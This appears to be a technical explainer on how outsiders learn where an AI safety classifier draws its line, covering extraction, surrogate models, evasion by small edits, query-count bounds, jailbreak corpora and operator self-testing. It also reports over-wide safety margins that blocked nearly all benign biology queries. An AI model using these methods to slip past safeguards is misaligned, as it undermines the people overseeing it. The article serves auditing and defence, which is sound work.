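# How outsiders can learn where an AI safety classifier draws its line, and how to limit it

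## Safety classifiers, their decision boundaries and who probes them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as allowed or blocked. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run safety classifiers alongside the main model to keep it from helping with things like weapons or computer break-ins. A guardrail consists of one or more classifiers and the rules for acting on their labels. A classifier's decision boundary is the line between the inputs it flags and those it lets through.

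Anyone who can send a request (a query) and see what happens to it learns a little about where the classifier's boundary lies. After enough queries, an outsider can begin to predict how the classifier will label requests that nobody has sent yet. This is useful to someone looking for gaps, and just as useful to a researcher checking whether the system blocks people it shouldn't.

### From text to score to verdict

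Classifiers of this kind produce a number first, the score, and the operator chooses a threshold from which an input counts as flagged. A spam filter small enough to work by hand shows the mechanics. It checks a message for four words and adds up their weights:

score = 2 × free + 3 × prize + 1 × click − 2 × meeting

Each word counts as 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't, and the filter flags any message that scores 4 or more. "Click for your prize" scores 4, so the filter flags it. "Are you free for a meeting?" scores 0 and gets through. A colleague's message, "the raffle prize is free, click here to enter", scores 6 and goes to the spam folder. This is a false positive, a harmless input that the classifier flags. A spam message whose only weighted words are "free" and "click" scores 3 and gets through. The filter is linear, meaning that each word shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless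 of the other words. Its boundary is the flat surface where the weighted sum equals 4.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose the filter handles 100 spam messages and 1,000 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Spam caught | Spam missed | Harmless messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 65 | 35 | 2 (0.2%) |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 10 (1%) |
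| 3 | 92 | 8 | 50 (5%) |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 catches 15 more spam messages but adds 8 false positives. Lowering it again to 3 catches only 12 more and adds 40 false positives. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), calls the share of attacks that a guardrail lets through its "pass guardrail rate", which would be 20% at threshold 4.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most of a filter's flags wrong. If the same 100 spam messages arrive among a million harmless ones, the filter at threshold 4 catches 80 of them but also flags 10,000 harmless messages, so more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Serious misuse is presumably a very small share of what people send to a chatbot, which is why operators who block flagged messages aim for false-positive rates well below 1%.

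A flag that only feeds a monitoring system can be looser. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude adds a short safety assessment after each of its responses. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they are affected by its mistakes.

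### Constitutional Classifiers, from rules to refusals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described one working design in two papers. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that names the permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's web summary of the paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

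To turn the rules into training data, the researchers use a language model that has no safety training. The model writes requests covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers add variants by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks (inputs written to obtain an answer that the safeguards should prevent). They also generate new attacks automatically and add harmless requests to limit false positives. They then fine-tune existing language models on this data, which means training them further for this one task. The models learn the decision boundary from the examples, without anyone writing it down.

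The 2025 system has two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes the threshold. A stop cannot be undone, so whether an answer is completed depends on the highest estimate it reaches.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The whole system could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals. It could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries.

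These choices greatly affect the refusal rate. An early prototype, built and tuned mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version of the method, using the prototype's rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74%. With a separate set of rules on chemical weapons, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

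The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with its prompt, because attackers had found ways to get answers that looked harmless on their own. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, but putting a cheap first stage in front of it brought the total cost well below that of the two-classifier system.

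The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. While the main model generates text, it computes internal numbers called activations, and the probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the products. The spam filter does the same arithmetic with far fewer features. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe for the open model Gemma 3 27B would have roughly 190,000 weights and need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe's score is a running average over recent tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it.

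A high probe score does not block anything. It sends the exchange to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and this happened to about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

where positive numbers lean towards harmful and negative ones towards harmless. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4 (invented values), the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and with a threshold of 0 the exchange goes through. The first stage can therefore be trigger-happy at little cost to users. In an earlier two-stage version without the probe, the researchers set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of known attacks, and the second so that the classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

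Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems they built:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language web account, says the final system adds roughly 1% to computing and refuses 87% less often than the original. The refusal rate did fall, but the 87% figure is a loose comparison between the new rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% reported in 2025, which was an increase over an unguarded model, measured per conversation and under different rules. Compared with the rebuilt last-generation system, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused less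 than the final one. The final system mainly reduced the computing needed and did better against hired attackers. The web account also describes the refusals as being "on harmless queries", whereas the paper counts all flagged queries, including harmful ones, over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

The design is still in use. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, a probe checks every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes whatever it flags to a second stage.

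### Policy, boundary and behaviour

Companies usually allow biology homework, but a user whose homework gets blocked may conclude that it's forbidden. The written policy describes what the company wants to block. The decision boundary is where the trained classifier and its threshold actually divide requests. The refusals a user sees can differ from both, because other parts of the system also refuse requests.

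A classifier's decision boundary differs from the policy it enforces partly through error and partly by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very likely benign content that the classifier blocks out of caution. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the margin was so wide that almost all biology queries fell inside it. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to include detailed exemptions for benign uses, retrained the classifier, and cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own tests. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm.

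Raising the threshold would also have reduced interventions, but it would have let through any dangerous requests that scored just above the old threshold. Retraining instead changes which requests get high scores. In the spam filter, raising the threshold would mean raising the 4, while retraining would mean changing the weight of "free".

Boundaries can also become stricter. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension, a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. For Fable 5.1, which has stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and expected it to block some benign uses. Yet Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session under the September changes. A boundary measured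 in July may therefore be out of date by October.

Users can mistake other failures for classifier refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, distinguishes refusals by the classifier from error codes for requests that fail validation and from refusals that the main model writes itself as ordinary text. Only the first kind gives information about the classifier. Wang and colleagues state formally that a jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" *and* the model still produces harmful content, so a request can fail even when the guardrail lets it through. In the 2025 tests, Claude refused 14% of the jailbreak prompts with no classifier, and an outsider who attributed those refusals to the classifier would misjudge its boundary.

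A flagged request doesn't always produce a visible refusal. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. For developers who switch on such a fallback, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those turns get no new verdict from the first model's classifier. Verified life scientists can also get more permissive biology safeguards, so the system can correctly block a request from one account and allow it from another. And because the system also scores the generated text, which varies between attempts, a borderline prompt may pass on one attempt and fail on the next even if the classifier hasn't changed.

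### What outsiders have, and what they want

At a minimum, an outsider has public data, such as published rules, research papers and collections of past attacks. For the spam filter, this might be a folder of old spam and a notice that the filter targets prize offers.

The next level of access is a yes/no answer, which shows only whether an input was flagged. A score reveals much more. If an outsider sends the spam filter the single word "free", a yes/no answer reveals only that the message passed, while a score of 2 reveals the word's weight. An outsider who has the weights and the threshold, as with classifiers that developers release for download, can compute every verdict on their own computer without sending the operator a query. Wang and colleagues call a model "black-box" when its internal states are inaccessible, for example because people can only use it over a remote connection.

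Developers who use Claude get slightly more information than a yes or no. A classifier refusal comes with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation, but Anthropic does not list a score as part of the response.

The most ambitious aim is extraction, which means copying a classifier by learning enough about it to predict its verdicts on new inputs. This is usually done by training a surrogate, a model that imitates those verdicts. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it and the original agree. A surrogate can match every verdict even if its weights and threshold differ from the original's. For example, doubling every weight in the spam filter and setting the threshold at 8 would leave every verdict unchanged, so nobody could distinguish the two filters from their yes/no answers.

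Evasion requires much less, only a single input that the classifier should flag but doesn't. A spammer whose "free prize" message scores 5 can get it through by adding the word "meeting", which lowers the score to 3, without knowing anything about the rest of the filter. Against an AI system, the evasive request must also still get a useful answer from the main model. A universal jailbreak, one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field, is far more valuable to an attacker than a single prompt that happens to work.

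Others want to know which subjects the operator blocks and how wide the margin around them is. A surrogate model does not necessarily reveal this, because it can predict the classifier's verdicts well without giving reasons a person can understand.

Many people who ask where a classifier draws its line have good reasons. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Developers also complained about interventions, and the founder of one routing company told Axios that these were part of the reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

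Auditors also probe classifiers because company-wide averages hide high rates of wrongly blocked requests in particular fields. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have found nearly every professional question blocked. Sharma and colleagues likewise saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than the 0.38-point average suggests. To measure such an effect from outside, an auditor has to send many harmless requests close to the boundary and vary them a little at a time, which in the operator's logs can look much like someone preparing an attack.

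## What public data gives away

An outsider can learn about a safety classifier without sending it anything, which leaves no trace in the operator's logs. Public sources include published rules, papers on how developers trained their classifiers, guard models (safety classifiers that anyone can download and run), training sets, jailbreak corpora and users' complaints about wrongful blocks. Most of this material reveals much more about which subjects a classifier covers than about where it draws the line within a subject, unless the operator has published the classifier itself.

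### Rules and training recipes

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives an unusually complete description of a classifier. It lists nine categories of content that the Qwen3Guard models flag, from violence to copyright violation. Readers might not otherwise guess that a question about copyright can trigger a flag. The models sort content into safe, controversial and unsafe, but the report doesn't settle the hard cases. It defines "controversial" as content whose harm may depend on the context or be judged differently across applications.

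A longer list doesn't settle the hard cases either. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose default policy covers 8 main areas of risk, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types, but an operator can replace that policy, so the published list may not be the one in use. *ConsisGuard* (2026) summarises the risk categories in another guard model's "safety constitution", but warns that the constitution may not be exhaustive.

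A classifier may also fail to follow clear rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, by giving it the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often let through targeted insults, profanity and nudity, although the policy explicitly defines those categories. Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, followed the policy more closely. Someone who predicted Llama Guard's verdicts from the policy text would have expected many more flags than it gave.

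Published training recipes also reveal some detail about where a classifier draws its line. The Qwen Team trained its main classifier on more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and some generated, and had several Qwen models vote on the labels. To stop the classifier from reacting to innocent words, the team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. An outsider can guess from these pairs that the verb "make" won't trigger a flag by itself.

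The classifier's behavior also depends heavily on small choices in the recipe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made the classifier more permissive on borderline cases. The team used this effect to find controversial content by training a strict and a loose model and marking the samples on which they disagreed. But the report then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, although the first finding implies that the loose model should have them. Anyone rebuilding the classifier from the report would have to test which description is right.

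### When the classifier itself is public

Qwen3Guard is also available for download, in three sizes, so an outsider can get its verdict on any input. A company's guardrail may give a different verdict, depending on how the company has set it up. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. For some models, the wording of the instructions around the input also matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guard models with seven instruction templates. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point.

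The clearest case of public files exposing a filter is from 2022. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, came with a safety filter whose code was public but undocumented. The filter used a public model named CLIP to turn each generated image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then compared this embedding with 17 stored embeddings, each standing for a forbidden concept, and blacked out the image if its similarity to any of them passed that concept's threshold. The developers had published the 17 embeddings but not the words they represented.

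Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words by guessing. CLIP also converts text into embeddings, so they ran lists of likely words through it and looked for matches with the stored numbers. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. The filter also had three "special care" concepts, and it lowered its thresholds when an image came close to one of them. The researchers recovered two of these exactly and the third closely, and all three described children. After publication, they learned of a plain list of the concepts in a little-known public repository, which confirmed the result.

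The list also showed that the filter did not check for violence or gore, because all 17 concepts on it were sexual. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content, but Rando and colleagues argued that the secrecy had mainly kept people who built on the model from noticing the gap.

The attack worked because the code, thresholds, stored embeddings and CLIP were all public, and because the vocabulary for sexual content is limited. When a company runs its classifier on its own servers, outsiders have nothing comparable to check their guesses against, so they would have to send queries to the classifier.

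### Complaints about wrongful blocks

A user's complaint shows how the classifier handled a specific input, which a rulebook does not. Rando and colleagues ran into such a case when they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". In CLIP's embeddings, pictures of Trump happened to lie close to one of the forbidden concepts, a detail that a published policy, had there been one, would probably not have mentioned.

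The case was informative because it included a comparison with other names, which most complaints lack. A biologist's screenshot of a blocked question shows that the classifier flagged the question that day, but not which part of it mattered. Complaints also cluster where users are numerous and annoyed, and some concern refusals by the main model rather than the classifier. Still, fifty dated complaints about the same field would show an outsider roughly where the safety margin is wide. They would be just as useful to the operator, who can look up the scores.

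### What the corpora contain

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assembled JailbreakDB, the largest public collection of jailbreaks, from earlier work. The table compares it with the training data of two guard models. The figures for WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, come from *ExpGuard* (2026).

| Collection | Size | What the labels record |
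| --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakDB, jailbreaks | 445,752 prompts from 48 sources | That the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, and whether it uses a technique or just asks |
| JailbreakDB, harmless prompts | 1,094,122 prompts from 14 sources | That the prompt is harmless |
| WildGuard's training set | 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-answer pairs | Harm, in 13 risk categories |
| Qwen3Guard's training data | More than 1.19 million samples | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category |

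None of these labels is the output of a deployed classifier. JailbreakDB labels a prompt a "jailbreak" if someone wrote or generated it as an attempt, or if it is a plainly harmful request with no trick in it, whether or not any filter stopped it.

JailbreakDB is also less varied than its size suggests. Four of its 48 sources (WildJailbreak, ReNeLLM, FuzzLLM and TrickLLM) supply about 81% of the jailbreaks, while the smallest supplies three prompts. A surrogate trained on the whole collection would mostly learn the patterns in those four. Hong and colleagues advise people who test defences to sample as evenly as possible across sources and report results for each source.

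### Why a corpus is weak evidence about today's boundary

Published attacks become outdated. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success generally fell as the models got newer. The 500 real-world jailbreaks in Young's test set date from 2022 and 2023. A prompt from that period may have worked on a model that nobody offers any more and that had a different filter or none.

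People also tend to publish the attempts that worked, but an outsider needs examples from both sides of a boundary, preferably close together, to locate it. A corpus of spam that got past the toy filter would contain the "free prize" message with "meeting" added but not the blocked original, so an outsider couldn't tell from it that "meeting" had made the difference.

Even the label "worked" is unreliable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks written in languages with little training data. A check for refusal keywords counted 96.0% of them as successes, but a language model that judged the content of the answers counted 2.7%. Hong and colleagues had one judge model rate the same saved answers twice. It rated 83% to 94% of them harmful when shown the rewritten attack prompt, but only 3% to 18% when shown the original request. A corpus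 of "successful" attacks may therefore be full of prompts that got a useless answer, and an outsider can learn little about any safeguard from those.

Labels in different collections follow different policies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) draws on public moderation sets with 13, 14 and 19 categories of harm. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares guard models with 5, 9, 14 and 15 categories, and had to reduce all their verdicts to "flag or don't flag" to do so.

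Qwen3Guard's two modes make the disagreement measurable. The usual measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful items and most of its flags are right. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, Qwen3Guard-8B scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled Aegis evidently drew a stricter line than those who labelled OpenAI's dataset. A surrogate trained on both datasets would learn some mixture of the two lines, which may not match any operator's policy.

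Labels also conflict within a single dataset. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines cases where language models used as annotators disagreed about items from BeaverTails and WildGuard. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as rating the prompt instead of the answer. Others came from vague policies or from different views of what is acceptable in an informative answer about sex. The disputed items are the ones nearest the boundary, where an outsider most needs reliable labels.

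Finally, defenders use the same public data. The Qwen Team used harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the largest source in JailbreakDB, for the safety training of a chat model. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard model trained entirely on open-source and synthetic data. Anthropic rewrote its training examples in the style of known jailbreaks. Public prompts are therefore the ones a classifier is most likely to have learned to catch, so its verdicts on them are a poor guide to its verdicts on new prompts.

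### Public prompts against new ones

Young gave ten downloadable guard models 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 he had written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

That comparison exaggerates the problem for some models. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, and lenient models get nearly all of those right. Of the new prompts, 135 were harmful and only 10 harmless, so a model that misses most harmful prompts in both sets would still appear to do worse on the new one. Young's overall detection rates allow an estimate for harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last two columns allow for any outcome on the ten harmless new prompts.

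| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
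| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and large for the three strongest models. But the reported 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B disappears, because the model detects about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

It's less clear why the strong models drop. They may have seen the public prompts in training, but Young says he cannot prove this. He wrote the new prompts himself, in styles he expected to succeed, and with only 145 of them the margin of error is about 8 points. His labels may also be stricter than some operators' policies. In one of his examples, someone claiming to be a vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, a request that a chatbot company might well allow.

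*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop for a public detector from the company Protect AI. The detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not seen. The researchers take this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions inserted into a model's input to hijack it. JBB-Behaviors consists of direct requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, so the detector could have scored zero because it was built for a different task.

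*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives better evidence of how well training on public data carries over to other datasets. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts, and trained simple classifiers on language models' activations. He measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when he left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on that dataset.

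Part of the reason is that the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. A surrogate that an outsider trains on public data can go wrong in the same way. Still, 0.912 is far better than guessing, so public data does teach a classifier a good deal about what malicious prompts generally look like, but it doesn't reveal a particular operator's threshold or exceptions.

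### From one guard model to another

An outsider who can't download the deployed classifier might study a similar one and hope the findings carry over. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found almost no carry-over between four guard models that check images together with text. They altered harmless photographs, too slightly for people to notice, to make a guard model flag them. The altered photographs fooled the model they were made for in 75.6% to 85.9% of tests, but fooled the other three in only 0.7% to 3.7%.

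This is only partly reassuring, because the study made harmless images get flagged, and getting a harmful request through is a different problem. The researchers also had no reason to seek transfer, because in their scenario a company sabotages a competitor's filter and wouldn't want the same images to set off its own. They tuned each change to the internals of one model, and they attribute the low transfer to the models' different vision encoders, the parts that turn images into numbers. Changes that small are specific to the encoder they were fitted to.

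With ordinary text, by contrast, different models often make mistakes on the same prompts. In Young's test, 291 of the 1,445 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guard models. Given each model's error rate, only about 140 would have done so if the mistakes were unrelated. Some prompts are evidently hard for guard models in general, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. An outsider can therefore probably learn something about one text classifier's weak areas from another's, even though the two disagree on many prompts. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts and Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0%, so the first would be a very bad guide to the second's boundary.

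### How an operator can test its own exposure

Young and Fomin compared classifiers with dataset labels. Neither tried to predict a deployed guardrail's verdicts from public material alone. An operator needs to know how accurate such predictions would be, and is well placed to measure this because it has the verdicts.

1. List everything public that bears on the classifier: rules, papers, help pages, released models and data, the corpora used in training, and complaints. Note the date of each item, the version it refers to and what its labels mean.
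2. Train a surrogate on this material and nothing else. The people who do this should not see the classifier's verdicts or scores. (A surrogate trained on the classifier's own answers is a stronger attack, and a later section deals with it.)
3. Remove duplicates across datasets, sample evenly from the sources, and tune the surrogate by leaving out one dataset at a time, as Fomin did. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that also fixes the threshold in advance at a low false-positive rate, which stops the testers from picking whichever threshold happens to look best.
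4. Collect fresh traffic that arrived after the surrogate was finished, and compare the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's verdicts. Count the flagged and the allowed inputs separately.
5. Do the same with a crude rule that anyone could write from the published list of topics.

The crude rule matters because some of the agreement costs an outsider nothing. Suppose the operator of the spam filter tests 1,000 new messages, of which the filter flags 40 (the numbers are invented):

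| Way of predicting | Flagged messages predicted (of 40) | Allowed messages wrongly predicted as flagged (of 960) | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the filter allows everything | 0 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Assume it flags any message with "prize" | 22 | 15 | 96.7% |
| Surrogate trained on public material | 26 | 12 | 97.4% |

Overall agreement is nearly the same in all three rows because most messages are harmless, so the more useful comparison is how many of the filter's flags an outsider can predict. An outsider who has read only the notice that the filter targets prize offers can predict 22, more than half, and all the other public material raises that to 26. With so few flagged messages, the difference could be luck. An operator with a low refusal rate will need a lot of traffic to measure it more reliably. At the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its latest system, it takes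 about 80,000 exchanges to collect 40 flagged ones.

Random traffic also contains few inputs close to the boundary, so it's worth adding a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. NotInject, a public set of this kind, uses prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The operator should write its own set for this test, because the surrogate may have been trained on the public ones.

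If the surrogate clearly beats the crude rule, the operator can retrain it, leaving out a different source each time, to see which omission hurts its predictions most. If removing a source changes nothing, that source reveals little that the others don't, which helps the operator decide whether to withhold it.

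## How many queries it takes to find a boundary

An outsider who has learned what they can from public material can then query the classifier. Researchers have worked out how many queries it takes to find the boundary of very simple classifiers. Nobody has done this for a guardrail, but the simple cases help explain why the number can range from a few dozen to several million.

### The counting bound

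In the worst case, a yes/no answer rules out at most half of the classifiers that fit everything the outsider has seen so far. An outsider who starts with N possible classifiers therefore needs at least log2 N answers to be sure of identifying the right one, where log2 N is the number of times you can halve N before reaching 1. In information theory terms, each yes/no answer carries at most one bit.

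The four-word spam filter checks only whether each word is present, so it distinguishes 16 kinds of message. There are 65,536 ways to label these kinds as flagged or passed, but only 1,882 of them can come from adding up word weights and comparing the total with a threshold. Since each query has two possible results and log2 1,882 is about 10.9, no method can guarantee learning how the filter labels every kind in fewer than 11 queries. Sending one message of each kind always works and takes 16 queries, so knowing that the filter is linear saves at most five.

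The counting bound is a minimum, and an attacker may need far more queries. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the example of a filter that flags every message except two. If the filter checks which of 20 words are present, there are 1,048,576 possible messages. For an attacker who knows one of the two exceptions, the counting bound for finding the other is only 20 queries. But almost every query returns "flagged" and rules out only one message, so the search takes about half a million queries on average.

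An answer gives a full bit of information only when the system is equally likely to refuse or allow the query. Anthropic's latest system refuses about 0.05% of traffic, so a person who sends it ordinary requests learns about 0.006 bits from each answer. They would need about 160 of these answers to learn as much as one well-chosen query can reveal.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a more general version. If each answer carries I bits and the attacker accepts a probability ε of naming the wrong candidate, the number of queries is at least

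((1 − ε) × log2 N − 1) / I

The paper's main formula, log2(1/ε) / I, can't hold for every yes/no property. If one answer reveals the property without any noise, the attacker needs only one query, however small ε is. The paper's experiments on seven language models support the general idea that attackers need fewer queries when they see more of the model's output. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries, compared with about a hundred if they also saw the model's raw scores for each word and a few dozen if they saw its full reasoning. The attacks were jailbreaks and attempts to recover hidden instructions or deleted text, so these numbers don't show how many queries it takes to copy a classifier.

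### Binary search

Suppose a spam filter flags any message in which the share of capital letters exceeds some secret value, say 0.3. An outsider who sees the filter pass an all-lowercase message and flag an all-capitals one knows that the value lies between 0 and 1. The outsider then tries the midpoint, 0.5, and the filter flags it, so the value lies between 0 and 0.5. A message at 0.25 passes, which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. The filter flags one at 0.375, which leaves 0.25 to 0.375. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width, and twenty narrow it to less than a millionth.

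Repeatedly halving a gap of width G until it is no wider than η takes log2(G/η) queries, rounded up. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) notes that no other method does better in the worst case.

The search finds one crossing of the boundary. If this filter also let through messages with 60% to 70% capitals, the outsider above would never have noticed.

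### Twenty features, with scores and without

Now take a spam filter with 20 features, each a number between 0 and 1 that measures how prominent a certain word is in the message. The filter is a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability that the message is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Suppose a filter uses 20 features of a message to compute a score p, where ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. Here w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. The filter flags the message when p is at least 0.5. If it reports p exactly, each query gives an outsider one linear equation, and 21 suitable equations determine the 20 weights and the constant. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this attack for any number of features d, where it takes d + 1 queries.

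An outsider can recover the whole four-word filter with five queries if it reports probabilities and uses a constant of −4 in place of its threshold of 4. For an empty message, it reports about 0.018, which converts to log-odds of −4, the constant. For the message "free", it reports about 0.119, which converts to −2. The difference, 2, is the weight of "free". Three more one-word messages reveal the other three weights.

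Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on logistic models trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies classified every test input the same way as the originals. The queries didn't depend on earlier answers, so an attacker could have sent them all in one batch.

With yes/no answers, the outsider has to find points on the boundary itself. Two points determine a line, three determine a plane, and 20 determine a flat boundary in a space of 20 features, provided that they don't line up. Finding each point takes a binary search of ten answers, so the total is about 200. This gives the weights relative to one another, which is enough to predict every verdict except those extremely close to the boundary. A cleverer method couldn't use many fewer answers, because 20 numbers known to one part in a thousand can describe roughly 2^200 different filters, and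 the counting bound requires 200 answers to tell that many apart.

The estimate of 200 assumes that the outsider knows what the 20 features are and can set each to any value. The outsider must also have pairs of flagged and unflagged messages to search between, and these searches must run in enough different directions. The filter must be linear, give the same answer every time (a later section covers noisy answers) and stay unchanged during the search. The estimate does not account for small errors in the boundary points, which can grow when the outsider solves for the weights.

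When Tramèr and colleagues tested searching along each feature separately, they needed about 2,050 yes/no answers on average, 50 times as many queries as with exact scores. They used about 50 answers per weight, compared with ten for the toy filter, presumably because they wanted a nearly exact copy.

An attacker can save queries by using a surrogate model to choose them. The attacker trains the surrogate on the classifier's answers to a first batch of queries, sends a next batch of inputs where the surrogate is least certain, and retrains it on the new answers. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples get labelled. With this method, matching a logistic model on more than 99% of inputs took 827 queries on average. The table gives the average number of queries for several kinds of model.

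| Model | With exact scores | With yes/no answers or labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, two classes | 41 (full agreement) | 827 (over 99%) |
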